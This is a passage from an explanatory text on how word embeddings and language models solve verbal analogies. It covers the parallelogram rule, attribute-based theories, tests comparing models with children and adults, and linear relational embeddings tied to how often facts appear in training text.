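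3. If the two ratios are equal for every word x, then man − woman and king − queen have the same product with every vector in the vocabulary. As long as those vectors point in enough different directions, the two differences must be identical. Rearranging gives queen = woman − man + king, which is the parallelogram rule.

The rule therefore works when the ratio of probabilities for A and B matches the ratio for C and D in every context. Some invented counts illustrate the condition:

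| Context word | Near "man" | Near "woman" | Near "king" | Near "queen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| beard | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| dress | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

"Throne" is forty times as common near "king" as near "man", but this doesn't disrupt the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen", because "throne" is equally common near "king" and "queen" and equally common near "man" and "woman". "Beard" is six times as common near "king" as near "queen", and six times as common near "man" as near "woman". "Dress" is four times as common near "queen" as near "king", and four times as common near "woman" as near "man".

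### Words built from attributes

The derivation doesn't explain why real text should meet this condition even approximately. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the condition from a simple model of words. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, feminine or masculine, adjective or noun, and each attribute independently affects which words appear together.

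In the simplest version, two words that agree on an attribute appear together 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that disagree appear together 1 − s times as often, where s is the strength of the attribute. Suppose royalty has strength 0.6 and gender 0.2. King and queen agree on royalty and disagree on gender, so they appear together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance. King and woman disagree on both, so they appear together 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 times as often as chance.

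King and queen differ only in gender, so in the ratio of how often each appears near some word x, the royalty factor cancels and only the gender factor remains. The ratio for man and woman reduces to the same factor, so the condition on ratios holds.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplied factors into a sum, with one term for each attribute. The embedding then needs one dimension per attribute, plus a constant. With the strengths above, the vectors are:

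| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.83 | −0.45 |
| woman | −0.83 | +0.45 |
| king | +0.83 | −0.45 |
| queen | +0.83 | +0.45 |

Woman − man + king gives (+0.83, +0.45), exactly the vector for queen. The table also shows that an embedding with only enough dimensions for royalty would give king and queen the same vector, because stronger attributes take up the first dimensions. Without the logarithm, the embedding gains extra dimensions for combinations of attributes, such as royalty together with gender, which distort the parallelogram. This explains the earlier finding that embeddings built from PMI solve more analogies than embeddings built from the plain ratios.

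Korchinski and colleagues tested the theory on Wikipedia text, using a standard set of 19,544 analogy problems in 13 families, such as hand:hands::rat:rats. In one test, they set to zero every co-occurrence count between the two words of a pair in a family of analogies. Accuracy hardly fell. In the theory, the count for "king" and "queen" is only one of thousands that shape each word's vector, and the difference in gender also shows in how often each word appears near "beard", "dress" and other words.

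This result is evidence against the "only if" in Turney's hypothesis, since a relation between two words can be recoverable from text in which they never appear together. It also makes relation construction harder to test. A pair's absence from the training text doesn't rule out retrieval, because the model may have learned the relation from the contexts in which each word appears separately.

### Relations that the theory leaves out

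In this model, D must differ from C in the same attributes, and in the same direction, as B differs from A. Many relations don't fit this rule. For example, hot:cold::tall:? and cold:hot::tall:? both have the answer "short", because "is the opposite of" holds in both directions. The parallelogram rule adds the vector from "hot" to "cold" to "tall" in the first problem and subtracts it in the second. It can reach "short" both times only if that vector is so small that "short" is the nearest word to "tall".

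Korchinski and colleagues name two further gaps. A word with several meanings, such as "bank", has several sets of attributes mixed into one vector. Some attributes also form a hierarchy. For example, "is a dog" applies only to animals. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the theory to hierarchies. It builds on the pattern that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind, tend to appear together more than chance would predict, and that this tendency fades quickly as their distance in WordNet grows.

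Yes-or-no attributes are also a poor way to describe quantities such as time. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them, and they proved that this regularity places the months on a closed loop. The same loop appears in simple word embeddings and inside large language models, so co-occurrence statistics seem to shape both.

The parallelogram rule can give the wrong answer when word vectors form a loop. If the twelve months sat evenly on a circle, the step from March to April would point in the opposite direction to the step from September to October, because the two steps lie on opposite sides. For March:April::September:?, the rule would add the March-to-April step to September and get August. The vectors still contain the right answer, but a solver has to rotate around the circle to reach it instead of adding a fixed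 step.

### How much credit does the rule deserve?

Liu and colleagues summarise two criticisms of the evidence that the rule works at all. In one, from 2016, Tal Linzen pointed out that the word nearest to B − A + C is often one of the three words in the question. In those cases, the expected answer ranks first only because the usual scoring excludes the question's words.

A made-up example shows why removing the input words matters. Let hand be (1, 1), hands (1.5, 2), rat (6, 1) and rats (7.6, 2.4). For hand:hands::rat:?, the rule computes hands − hand + rat = (6.5, 2). The nearest word is "rat", at a distance of 1.12, followed by "rats" at 1.17. Once the scorer removes "rat", the program's answer is "rats", which is correct. But the step from hand to hands contributed little, and a program that ignored the first pair and picked the nearest neighbour of "rat" could have given the same answer.

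In 2017 Anna Rogers, Aleksandr Drozd and Bofang Li raised a more general objection. They found that whether the rule gives the expected answer tends to depend more on how similar A, B and C are to one another than on the relation. A high score on a set of analogies may therefore reflect which words the set happens to contain.

These objections undermine the inference from a good score to a relation stored as a step in space, but not the derivation, which shows only what follows if the ratios match. A fairer test would count the input words as possible answers, or compare the rule with a program that answers by association. Korchinski and colleagues define accuracy over the whole vocabulary, with no words excluded, which addresses Linzen's objection but not the second one. The rule may still describe good answers even where it doesn't describe how a solver finds them, since Liu and colleagues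 found that it fits language models' answers better than people's.

### Pairs that never meet

Phrase counting also fails at a more basic level when two words never appear together, because LRA then gives the pair a row of zeros. Turney's program skipped four SAT questions for this reason, and would have skipped 22 without the substitutes from the thesaurus. Using the phrases of gallon:volume for quart:volume is already a small step beyond lookup, because the program treats gallon as a stand-in for quart.

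SAT questions understate how often word pairs lack usable co-occurrences, because people wrote the questions with common words and clear relations. In *Filling Missing Paths* (2018), Koki Washio and Tsuneaki Kato took four other collections of noun pairs and searched Wikipedia for grammatical links between the nouns, such as "X is Y" in "A dog is a mammal". In the largest collection, with 57,509 pairs, only 15.4 percent had a link that occurred often enough to use. Adding text raises this share slowly, because most words are rare and two rare words seldom share a sentence. Language models have a related difficulty with rare facts, which a later chapter describes.

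Washio and Kato trained a small neural network to predict the missing links. They collected about 218 million examples from Wikipedia, each consisting of two nouns and a link that joined them. The network took the embeddings of the two nouns and learned to give a high score to the link that had joined them and low scores to links drawn at random. It could then score the 30,000 most common links for any two nouns, even if the nouns had never appeared together.

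Some of the network's predictions were sensible, such as "X is a species of Y" for goose and creature, and "X is made from Y" for mug and plastic. Others were not, such as "X is shooter Y" for jacket and commodity.

Washio and Kato then added the best predictions to the record of each pair and had a second program label the relation, for instance as "kind of" or "part of". They scored the labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and mistaken labels. The score rose from 0.495 to 0.897 on the largest collection, but only from 0.463 to 0.489 on a collection in which nearly every pair already had a link.

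The large gain came mostly from information about the single words, which the predicted links had passed on. For example, a program can often predict that "creature" names a category, whatever the other word is. When the second program was also given the embeddings of the two words, it scored 0.969 without the predicted links and 0.970 with them. In some other collections, the links still gave a modest gain even with the embeddings.

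Washio and Kato (2018) applied the idea to LRA in *Neural Latent Relational Analysis to Capture Lexical Semantic Relations*. They trained a network to turn the embeddings of two words, and the difference between them, into a vector for the pair. During training, the vector had to match the phrases that joined the two words in Wikipedia. The trained network can produce a vector for any two words.

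They tested it on pairs that people had rated as better or worse examples of 69 relations. In one of these, the first word names something that expresses the second, as in laugh:happiness and nod:agreement. People gave handshake:cordiality a middling rating. LRA gave it zero because the search had found no phrase joining the words, while the network gave it 0.34. Across all the relations, the network's scores correlated at 0.36 with people's ratings, against about 0.25 for LRA and 0.32 for the differences between word vectors that the parallelogram rule uses. Averaging the network's scores with those differences raised the correlation to 0.39, so phrases and single-word vectors seem to carry partly different information.

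The network distinguished bad examples from good ones much less clearly than people did. People rated friendliness:wink as a very bad example because it reverses the relation, but the network gave it 0.26, not far below handshake:cordiality.

This is inference in a limited sense. The network had no record of handshakes and cordiality together, so it had to generalise from pairs such as nod and agreement. But the relation "expresses" had appeared many times in the training text between other words, so this is still degree 2. In the earlier study, every prediction had to come from the fixed list of 30,000 links, which makes the limit explicit.

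Silvia Necsulescu and colleagues came closer to construction in 2015, in work that Washio and Kato describe. They turned a corpus into a network of words joined by grammatical links, and connected two words that never occurred together through the words between them. In principle, the method could get from "tailor" to "wardrobe" through "clothes", the kind of chain that degree 3 requires. It found more related pairs than earlier methods, but a shortage of data still limited it because every link in the chain has to occur in the text.

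None of these methods can reach degrees 4 and 5, however large the corpus, because they get information about relations only from the corpus. A language model can also get this information from the prompt.

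## Do language models follow the relation or pick an associated word?

A model can answer a four-term analogy by using the first pair, or it can ignore that pair and pick a word associated with the third term. Young children often answer by association. *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to ...?" A four-year-old may reply "egg", while older children and adults say "chicken coop". Both answers are associated with "chicken", but only "chicken coop" fits the relation between horse and stable.

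### GPT-3 on word problems

The best-known early results come from Webb and colleagues, who tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Besides their letter-string and digit problems, they used four sets of word analogies that people had solved in earlier studies.

| Problem set | Problems | Example, with answer choices | GPT-3 compared with people |
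|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Verbal Analogy Test | 80 | rob:steal::cry:? (weep, laugh) | As good or better |
| Sternberg and Nigro | 200 | month:year::inch:? (foot, length) | As good or better |
| SAT questions | 374 | mason:stone, with five pairs to choose from | Better than the estimated student average |
| Jones and colleagues | 120 | diesel:fuel::bed:? (furniture, pillow) | Slightly worse |

In the sets with two choices, Webb and colleagues filled the blank with each choice and took the one GPT-3 gave the higher probability. They then added the problem and the chosen answer to the prompt for the next problem, because people also solve such problems one after another.

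GPT-3 was weakest on the last set, half of which are far analogies. Its odds of a correct answer were about three times as high on near problems as on far ones. People also found the far problems harder, but did better on them than GPT-3.

These scores don't show how GPT-3 found its answers, because they mix problems that require the first pair with problems that don't. In vegetable:cabbage::insect:?, the choices are "beetle" and "frog". Only a beetle is an insect, so a solver could choose correctly without seeing the first pair. In diesel:fuel::bed:?, both "furniture" and "pillow" go with "bed", so the solver needs to notice that diesel is a kind of fuel. Webb and colleagues checked for memorised problems by giving GPT-3 only A and B, and it showed no sign of knowing the rest. That check can't detect whether GPT-3 chose an answer from C alone.

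Other versions of GPT-3 performed quite differently. One that OpenAI had trained further on computer code did well on digit and letter problems but scored near chance on the UCLA word problems, while the original GPT-3 did relatively well on those. A model can therefore be good with invented patterns but poor with word relations, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

### Stories with the same events but different causes

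Webb and colleagues also used a test in which association helps much less. It consists of 18 short stories written for a study by Gentner and colleagues, each compared with pairs of other stories. In one of the 18, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again.

The solver then chooses between two stories about a country called Zerdia, which makes clever computers. In one, a neighbour attacks Zerdia but the neighbour's missiles miss, so Zerdia offers to sell it computers and the neighbour promises peace. In the other, Zerdia sells the neighbour a computer in return for a promise of peace, but the neighbour attacks anyway, using the computer to guide its missiles. The two stories have nearly the same characters, objects and events, so matching words gives a solver little help. Only the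 first has the same chain of causes as the story of the hawk.

GPT-3 chose the right story reliably in near comparisons, where the characters were similar, as with an eagle and a sportsman, but not in far ones, such as a hawk and a country. The 54 students who took the same test did clearly better, and 15 of them were right every time. Webb and colleagues then gave the stories to GPT-4, the next generation of the model, which was almost perfect on the near comparisons and above chance on the far ones.

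### Hiding the first pair

Researchers can check for association by giving a solver C alone. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, did this with word embeddings by returning the word nearest to C. He also tried moving from C in the opposite direction to the step from A to B. If this wrong direction also leads to the right answer, the answer was the only suitable word near C, and the relation wasn't needed to find it.

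Johnson and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They took their problems from Prowise Learn, a Dutch website where schoolchildren practise by playing games. They collected answers from 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 on 872 analogies in Dutch, then removed 17 faulty problems, leaving 855. Each problem had five answer options, all associated with C. For example, the options for tripping:falling::picking up:? were "clean", "junk", "mess", "room" and "thrift store". They also tested 120 Dutch-speaking adults, about four for each problem.

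They gave the same problems to eight models. Two of them, RobBERT and XLM-V, belong to an older type that fills in a missing word instead of continuing a text. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model solves the full problem, A:B::C:?.
2. The model sees only "C is to ?".
3. Johnson and colleagues remove every problem that the model solved in step 2, and look at its score on the full version of those that remain.

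The table shows the results in percent. The last column gives the score of 12-year-olds on the problems that remained for each model.

| Model | Full problem | C only | Full problem, where C only had failed | 12-year-olds on those problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 60 | 80 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 58 | 76 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 62 | 73 | 40 |
| Aya | 67 | 49 | 54 | 49 |
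| XLM-V | 59 | 28 | 51 | 55 |
| Command-R | 57 | 42 | 50 | 53 |
| RobBERT | 56 | 29 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-3 | 55 | 31 | 47 | 52 |

The figures for GPT-3 in the last two columns are doubtful. Johnson and colleagues list 359 remaining problems for it, the same number as for GPT-4o, but about 590 should remain if GPT-3 scored 31 percent on C alone.

Every model could solve a good number of problems without the first pair. The three best models solved about 60 percent this way, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association, as young children do.

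That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The second step shows that a model *can* get the answer from C alone, but not that it does so when A and B are there. The adults solved 57 percent of the problems from C alone, nearly as many as the best models, yet few psychologists would say that adults solve children's analogies mainly by association. The result reflects the problems at least as much as the models, because many of the problems have one option that fits C better than the others in several ways.

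The third step is more informative because a model that always ignored the first pair would give the same wrong answers again and score about zero on the remaining problems. A model that guessed would score 20 percent. Claude scored 80 percent, and even the weakest models scored around 50 percent, so the first pair must have changed many answers from wrong to right.

The totals also allow a rough comparison for Claude, which solved about 735 of the 855 full problems. It solved about 90 percent (461 of 512) of the problems that it had also solved with C alone, where association was enough, and about 80 percent (274 of 343) of those that it had failed with C alone. Some of this gap may exist only because the problems in the second group are harder in general.

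The third step still has a weakness. "Picking up is to ?" is an odd question, and a model may do better on the full problem partly because it looks like a normal one. Johnson and colleagues did not run a stricter experiment that applies the third condition for evidence of construction and changes only the first pair.

### Tempting options and shared mistakes

Even a solver that uses the first pair can be distracted by a strong associate of C. Psychologists tracked the eye movements of children up to age eight and found that they tend to look at C first and sometimes ignore A and B. The children do better when the task makes them look at A and B first.

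Johnson and colleagues estimated how tempting the wrong options were by measuring how close each option was to C in three sets of word embeddings. Children and all eight models except Claude did worse when a wrong option was closer to C. On the problems that remained after step 3, this effect persisted for Aya, Command-R, GPT-3 and RobBERT, but was not reliable for GPT-4o, Gemini, XLM-V or Claude. On the full set of problems, children and every model except Claude also did worse when the distance between the two pairs was greater.

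Models therefore seem less likely to choose a word merely because it is associated as they improve. Eight models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in more than ability. Still, the results for the weaker models shouldn't be assumed to hold for stronger ones without a new test.

If models and children used the same process, they should also make the same mistakes. For each problem that a model got wrong, Johnson and colleagues compared its choice with the wrong option that children chose most often. They measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

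kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two solvers both get the same 100 problems wrong and choose the same wrong option on 40 of them. If each problem has four wrong options and the solvers have no preference among them, chance would produce 25 matches on average, so kappa is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.2. A kappa of 1 means the solvers always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts.

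The models agreed with one another far more than with the children, especially when they were of the same type. This counts against the simple idea that a language model behaves like a seven-year-old who says "egg". However, two solvers can both be drawn to associated words and still choose different ones, because they learned their associations from different experience. The errors of Gemini and GPT-4o were somewhat similar to those of the adults, but Claude's were not. That comparison rests on little data, since there were only about four adults per problem and the best models made mistakes on only about one problem in seven.

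### Answers without options

Open problems show what kind of word people and models come up with when they have no options to guide them.

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, took analogy problems from three earlier collections, removed the last word, and collected about 30 answers to each from people. The problems included answer:riddle::solution:?, which stays within one domain, and answer:riddle::key:?, which moves to another. People often disagreed, and the most common answer accounted for only about half of the responses on average.

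They then tested which rule better predicted these answers. For every problem, they ranked a vocabulary of more than two million words by closeness to B − A + C (the parallelogram rule) and, separately, by closeness to C alone. A better rule should rank people's answers nearer the top. With GloVe embeddings, which are learned from word co-occurrence counts, closeness to C gave the better rank to 57 percent of the answers that the two rules ranked differently. The parallelogram rule did about as well on the most common answer but worse on the rest.

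Besides predicting answers, the rule can be tested on whether it matches people's judgments of how similar two relations are. In a separate experiment, people rated how similar the relations in two pairs were, and Peterson and colleagues compared the ratings with the similarity of the steps B − A and D − C. The two matched well for pairs such as farmer:tractor and conductor:baton, but not for synonyms or for opposites such as old:young.

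People's judgements also depend on the order in which they read the word pairs, which a fixed step between points cannot reproduce. People who read angry:smile and then exhausted:run rated the relations as fairly similar, 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the order was reversed, the rating was 2.36. Perhaps the first order suggests "doesn't want to", since an angry person doesn't want to smile and an exhausted one doesn't want to run, while the reverse order suggests "causes", which fits running and exhaustion but not smiling and anger. Distance is the same in both directions, so a rule based on distance has to give both orders the same score.

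A second mismatch involves three pairs. If similarity falls with distance as s = e^(−d), then the ordinary rule that one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together becomes:

s(X, Z) ≥ s(X, Y) × s(Y, Z)

Nurse:patient resembles mother:baby because a nurse looks after a patient as a mother looks after a baby. Mother:baby resembles frog:tadpole because a baby grows into an adult as a tadpole grows into a frog. If both comparisons score 0.8 for similarity, nurse:patient and frog:tadpole should score at least the product, 0.64, but they make a poor analogy. In nine of twelve such sets, people's ratings fell below the minimum by more than chance would explain. People evidently choose which of a pair's relations to use based on the pair it is compared with.

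### Models on the same problems

Liu and colleagues gave all 846 of these open problems to six recent models, including GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered every problem ten times for each of four wordings, which produced 203,040 responses in all. The earlier study had gathered 26,265 responses from people.

They then asked 390 people to rate completed analogies by how similar the relation between C and D was to the relation between A and B, from 1 (extremely different) to 7 (extremely similar). They used the problems from the largest of the three collections and left out answers that only one person or one model had given.

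People rated the answers of five of the six models higher than the human answers, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale for GPT-5-mini, 0.17 for o4-mini and between 0.08 and 0.15 for the other three. The smaller of the two Qwen models had almost no advantage. The differences are small, though most are statistically clear.

For novice:inexperience::child:?, models tended to answer "immaturity" and people "youth". "Immaturity" is the better answer because it is a quality of a child similar to a novice's inexperience, while "youth" fits more loosely. Another example is diary:person::crown:?, for which models nearly always gave "monarch", while people more often said "king" or "queen".

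When only the most frequent answer to each problem counted, none of the models still did reliably better than people, and two did slightly worse. The most frequent answer made up 85 percent of the models' responses but only 64 percent of people's. People gave many unusual answers, some of them poor, which lowered their average. A crowd of people will vary more than repeated runs of one model, and Liu and colleagues also set the models to ignore the least likely words, which removes some odd answers. The models' advantage is therefore better evidence that they were consistent than that they understood relations better than people do.

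### Why closeness to C predicts answers but not their quality

Closeness to C was again the better overall predictor of which answers models and people gave, but it did not explain which answers people liked. Liu and colleagues tried to predict how much higher people rated the model answers than the human ones on each problem. The model answers had a larger advantage when they followed the parallelogram rule more closely than the human answers did, and a slightly smaller advantage when they were closer to C than the human answers were. Less common words also received higher ratings, but the parallelogram effect remained after Liu and colleagues accounted for this.

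The two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. A rule that predicts what a person or a model will say has to pick out a handful of words from two million. Nearly every answer, good or bad, has something to do with C, so closeness to C rules out almost the whole vocabulary. The plausible words that remain are all fairly close to C, and a good answer differs from a poor one by having the right relation to it.

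Some invented numbers for novice:inexperience::child:? make this concrete. Lower ranks mean that a rule considers the word a better answer.

| Answer | Rank by closeness to C | Rank by parallelogram rule | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| immaturity | 60 | 5 | 6 |
| youth | 8 | 90 | 4.5 |
| toys | 5 | 3,000 | 2 |

If people give all three answers, closeness to C predicts them better than the parallelogram rule does, with an average rank of 24 against 1,032. But the parallelogram rule orders the answers correctly by quality, while closeness to C reverses that order.

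The example also shows how one bad miss can dominate an average. In the real data, 1 percent of the answers accounted for half of the parallelogram rule's average rank for people and 80 percent of it for models. Near the top of the list, the parallelogram rule was the better predictor. It captured more of people's answers than closeness to C did within the first 33 words, and more of the models' answers within the first 80.

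Liu and colleagues strengthened the rule by adjusting the GloVe vectors so that B − A + C fell closer to D. They trained the adjustment on 123,454 analogies, leaving out every word pair that appeared in the answers they wanted to predict. After the adjustment, the rule's first guess matched 9.8 percent of people's answers, up from 4.8 percent, and 13.0 percent of the models' answers, up from 6.3 percent. These figures are still low, but the gain can't come from storing the tested pairs, because the adjustment was trained on other word pairs with similar relations.

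These results do not show that the models calculate parallelograms. Liu and colleagues also measured how well the parallelogram rule held among the vectors inside the four models whose weights are public. Those vectors predicted people's ratings much worse than GloVe did.

Raters prefer the most obvious reading of a relation, which biases the ratings. For diary:person::biography:?, the models answered "subject", since a diary is about a person. People mostly answered "author", since a person writes a diary. Both answers are sensible, but "author" was rated higher. For sing:dirge::cook:?, raters preferred "meal" to "feast", although a feast is a special kind of meal as a dirge is a special kind of song. A low rating can therefore mean that a model followed a relation that fewer people had in mind.

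### Could the models have remembered these answers?

Only models gave 58.9 percent of the distinct answers, but this is weak evidence against memorisation because only 31 people answered each problem. If 2 percent of all people would give a certain answer, the chance that none of 31 people gives it is 0.98 to the power of 31, or about 53 percent. Many ordinary answers would therefore be missing from the human list by chance. The six models together gave 240 responses to each problem, so unusual words had more chances to appear.

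The models may also be pairing words that often occur together in books, such as "crown" and "monarch". The relations are familiar too. The largest collection that Liu and colleagues used has ten broad types, including kinds (flower:tulip), parts (car:engine), opposites (old:young) and causes (joke:laughter). The Dutch problems are similar, with pairs such as pan:cooking and gate:city. Most of them belong to degree 1, and a few come closer to degree 2. In giant:mountain::dwarf:mouse, for example, the shared property of size is obvious, but few texts are likely to mention a dwarf and a mouse together for that reason.

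The Dutch experiment is good evidence that the strongest models use the first pair to choose among words associated with C. But because the relations are so common, the models are still retrieving a stored relation, as when a model applies "is kept in" to wrench:toolbox::goldfish:? and answers "bowl".

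## What happens when a relation or a word pair is rare in the training text?

The problems in the previous chapter mostly used common relations between common words. A solver that depends on retrieval should do worse as the relation or word pair becomes rarer in its training text, but if it can construct relations, its accuracy should drop less.

Some relations seldom appear in text for any pair, such as the one between Saint Crispin and shoemakers. In other cases, such as piano and acorn, the relation is familiar and only the pair is rare. Reasoning can make up for a rare pair, but it can't supply a fact the solver never learned, such as which trade Crispin protects.

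### A relation as one matrix and one offset

To study how rarity affects stored relations, researchers first need a way to recognise a stored relation inside a network. In 2023 Evan Hernandez and colleagues proposed a method based on *linear relational embeddings*, an older idea of Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton. A language model that continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" does so through many layers of complicated calculation. As Xia and Kalita (2025) explain in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Hernandez and colleagues asked whether one much simpler calculation would give the same answer:

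o ≈ W × s + b

Here s is the vector for the subject, Miles Davis, at a middle layer of the network, and o is the final vector, which the network uses to predict the next word. The matrix W is a table of numbers that combines the numbers in s into new ones, and the offset b is a list of numbers added to the result. W and b are specific to the relation "plays the instrument" and are the same for every musician.

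For example, using made-up vectors of two numbers, let the rows of W be (0, 1) and (2, 0), and let b be (1, 0). If the vector for Miles Davis is (1, 3), multiplying it by W gives (3, 2), and adding b gives (4, 2), which could be the vector for "trumpet". If the vector for Cat Stevens is (2, 1), the same steps give (1, 4) and then (2, 4), which could be the vector for "guitar".

The parallelogram rule is the special case in which W changes nothing and the relation is just the offset. A matrix can also express relations that the parallelogram rule cannot. Suppose "hot" is (1, 1) and "cold" is (−1, 1). A matrix that reverses the sign of the first number turns each word into the other, but no single offset can do both. If the months are spaced evenly in order around a circle, a matrix that rotates the circle by 30 degrees turns each month into the next.

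Researchers can estimate W and b from only eight examples of a relation:

1. They give the model a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", after a few completed examples with other musicians, and record s and o.
2. They calculate how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly. These rates of change form a matrix.
3. They multiply this matrix by s and subtract the result from o, which leaves an offset.
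4. They repeat this for all eight examples and average the matrices and the offsets.
5. They multiply the average matrix by a scaling factor, because it tends to understate how much o changes.

The result then has to work for musicians outside the eight. *Faithfulness* is the share of cases in which W and b lead to the same word as the full network. To measure *causality*, which is stricter, researchers use W to calculate an edit to the vector for Miles Davis that should make the network answer "guitar", and count how often such edits succeed. A successful edit means that the network's answer depends on the information that W picks out.

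Some relations fit this form much better than others. Hernandez and colleagues could approximate more than 80 percent of cases for a country's largest city, but less than 30 percent for a star's constellation.

### Counting how often facts appear

One possible reason for the difference is that text mentions large cities more often than stars. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using 25 factual relations such as a country's capital, a company's chief executive and a person's mother. They dropped one relation, a landmark's continent, from the analysis because the answer was Antarctica 74 percent of the time.

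Most companies keep their training text secret, but the developers of OLMo, a family of open models, publish theirs. Merullo and colleagues searched about two trillion tokens of this text for more than 10,000 names. They counted how often the two names in a fact appeared in the same stretch of text that the model processed at once. They did this for OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters, at eight points during training. They also tested GPT-J, an older open model with six billion parameters, using counts from its complete training text.

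Relations had higher causality scores when the subjects and answers of their facts appeared together more often in the training text (correlation 0.82). The correlation was weaker for how often the subjects appeared at all (0.66) and how often the answers did (0.59). The number of texts that mention Miles Davis therefore predicts the score less well than the number that mention him together with the trumpet.

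Merullo and colleagues also looked for a point beyond which the linear form was nearly always good, with an average causality above 0.9:

| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences per fact |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

The timing made little difference. When a relation had enough co-occurrences early in training, the model usually already had a good linear representation of it at that point.

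The quality of the linear form also gives a clue to what a model has read. Merullo and colleagues trained a program on OLMo to estimate how often an answer appeared in the training text, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65 percent of the answers, compared with 42 percent for a program that used only the model's confidence and accuracy. Single estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times, but the program estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

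A reliable version of this program would help researchers check the second condition for evidence of construction, that the relation or the pair is absent from the training text. But the program was barely better than a simple average at estimating how often two names appear *together*, which is the number researchers would need.

### What the thresholds don't show

The thresholds come from small models, and Llama 3.1 405B has more than fifty times as many parameters as OLMo-7B. The larger OLMo model needed fewer co-occurrences than the smaller one, so a much larger model might need fewer still. However, Merullo and colleagues point out that three models are too few to draw this conclusion.

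The relations are also all factual. Nobody can infer the name of a company's chief executive from what the company makes, so the model must have read it. But a solver can work out the link between a tailor and a wardrobe from other knowledge.

A model can also know a relation that has no good linear form. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training text only about 21 times on average, and the relation's causality score in OLMo-7B was 44 percent. But the model named the right constellation 84 percent of the time when the prompt included five examples. The gap was similar for products and the companies that make them. The model may store such facts one by one, or in a form that a matrix can't capture, and Merullo and colleagues leave this question open. For most other relations, accuracy and causality were close.

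The correlation doesn't prove that frequency produces the linear form, because frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, the kind of relation also seems to matter.

### Which kinds of relation fit a matrix?

Xia and Kalita applied the method to 38 of the 40 relations in a standard collection, omitting two for technical reasons. In 14 of these, the second word is a different form of the first, as in hand:hands. The other 24 concern facts or meanings, such as the colour of a thing. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the simple calculation gave the same word as GPT-J.

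| Kind of relation | Matrix only | Matrix and offset |
|---|---|---|
| Word forms | 90 | 95 |
| Facts and meanings | 40 | 61 |

For word forms, the matrix accounts for nearly all of the match with the model's answers, but the offset matters more for some other relations. In a test of Llama-7b on the colours of things, the matrix alone matched 19 percent of the model's answers, the offset alone 45 percent, and the two together 70 percent. The offset is the same for a banana and a tomato, so it can't explain why the answers for them differ. It may make colour words in general more likely, especially common ones. A good score for a relation can therefore come partly from favouring the right type of word, which resembles answering by association.

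In 2026 a second study compared the same 40 relations in a different way. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, call a relation linear if two matrices, L and R, can pick out exactly the related pairs:

L × first word = R × second word, only when the words are related

They looked for the best L and R for each relation in GloVe word embeddings and in the vectors of two small language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, and measured the remaining error. In all three, the error was zero for word forms, between 0.45 and 0.47 for facts, and between 0.81 and 0.92 for relations of meaning, such as opposites and parts. They conclude that relations in which each word has one partner are easier to encode linearly.

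However, the test nearly guarantees this result. Suppose the list of countries and languages links India to both Hindi and English, and Britain to English. Then L × India must equal both R × Hindi and R × English, and L × Britain must equal R × English. So L × Britain also equals R × Hindi, and the matrices fit the wrong pair Britain:Hindi. This happens in any embedding, however well it represents countries.

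The zeros for word forms are not very informative either. Most of these lists had 100 to 200 pairs, while each word was represented by at least 300 numbers. Matrices of that size can fit nearly any one-to-one list, even one that pairs words at random. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues scored the matrices on the pairs used to fit them, so the scores could reflect either a real regularity or an accidental fit. Xia and Kalita tested their matrices on new pairs, which makes their result for word forms more convincing.

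### Reaching a distant word through a nearer one

A linear relational embedding describes relations that the model has already stored. Rare word pairs pose a different problem, because the relation may be well known and the solver only has to detect that it holds between two words that seldom appear together.

RelBERT can represent the relation between any two words, even if they never appeared together. Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (*RelBERT*, 2023) built it from RoBERTa. They put a pair of words into a fixed sentence, ran it through the model and averaged the output vectors to get one vector for the pair. They then adjusted the model so that pairs with similar relations got similar vectors. RelBERT answered 73 percent of the SAT questions correctly, compared with 56 percent for Turney's phrase counting.

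RelBERT could also recognise relations left out of its special training. It still handled "is a kind of" after Ushio and colleagues removed every example of that relation. RoBERTa had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text in which the relation appears, so this isn't construction. Ushio and colleagues think their training drew out knowledge already in the model.

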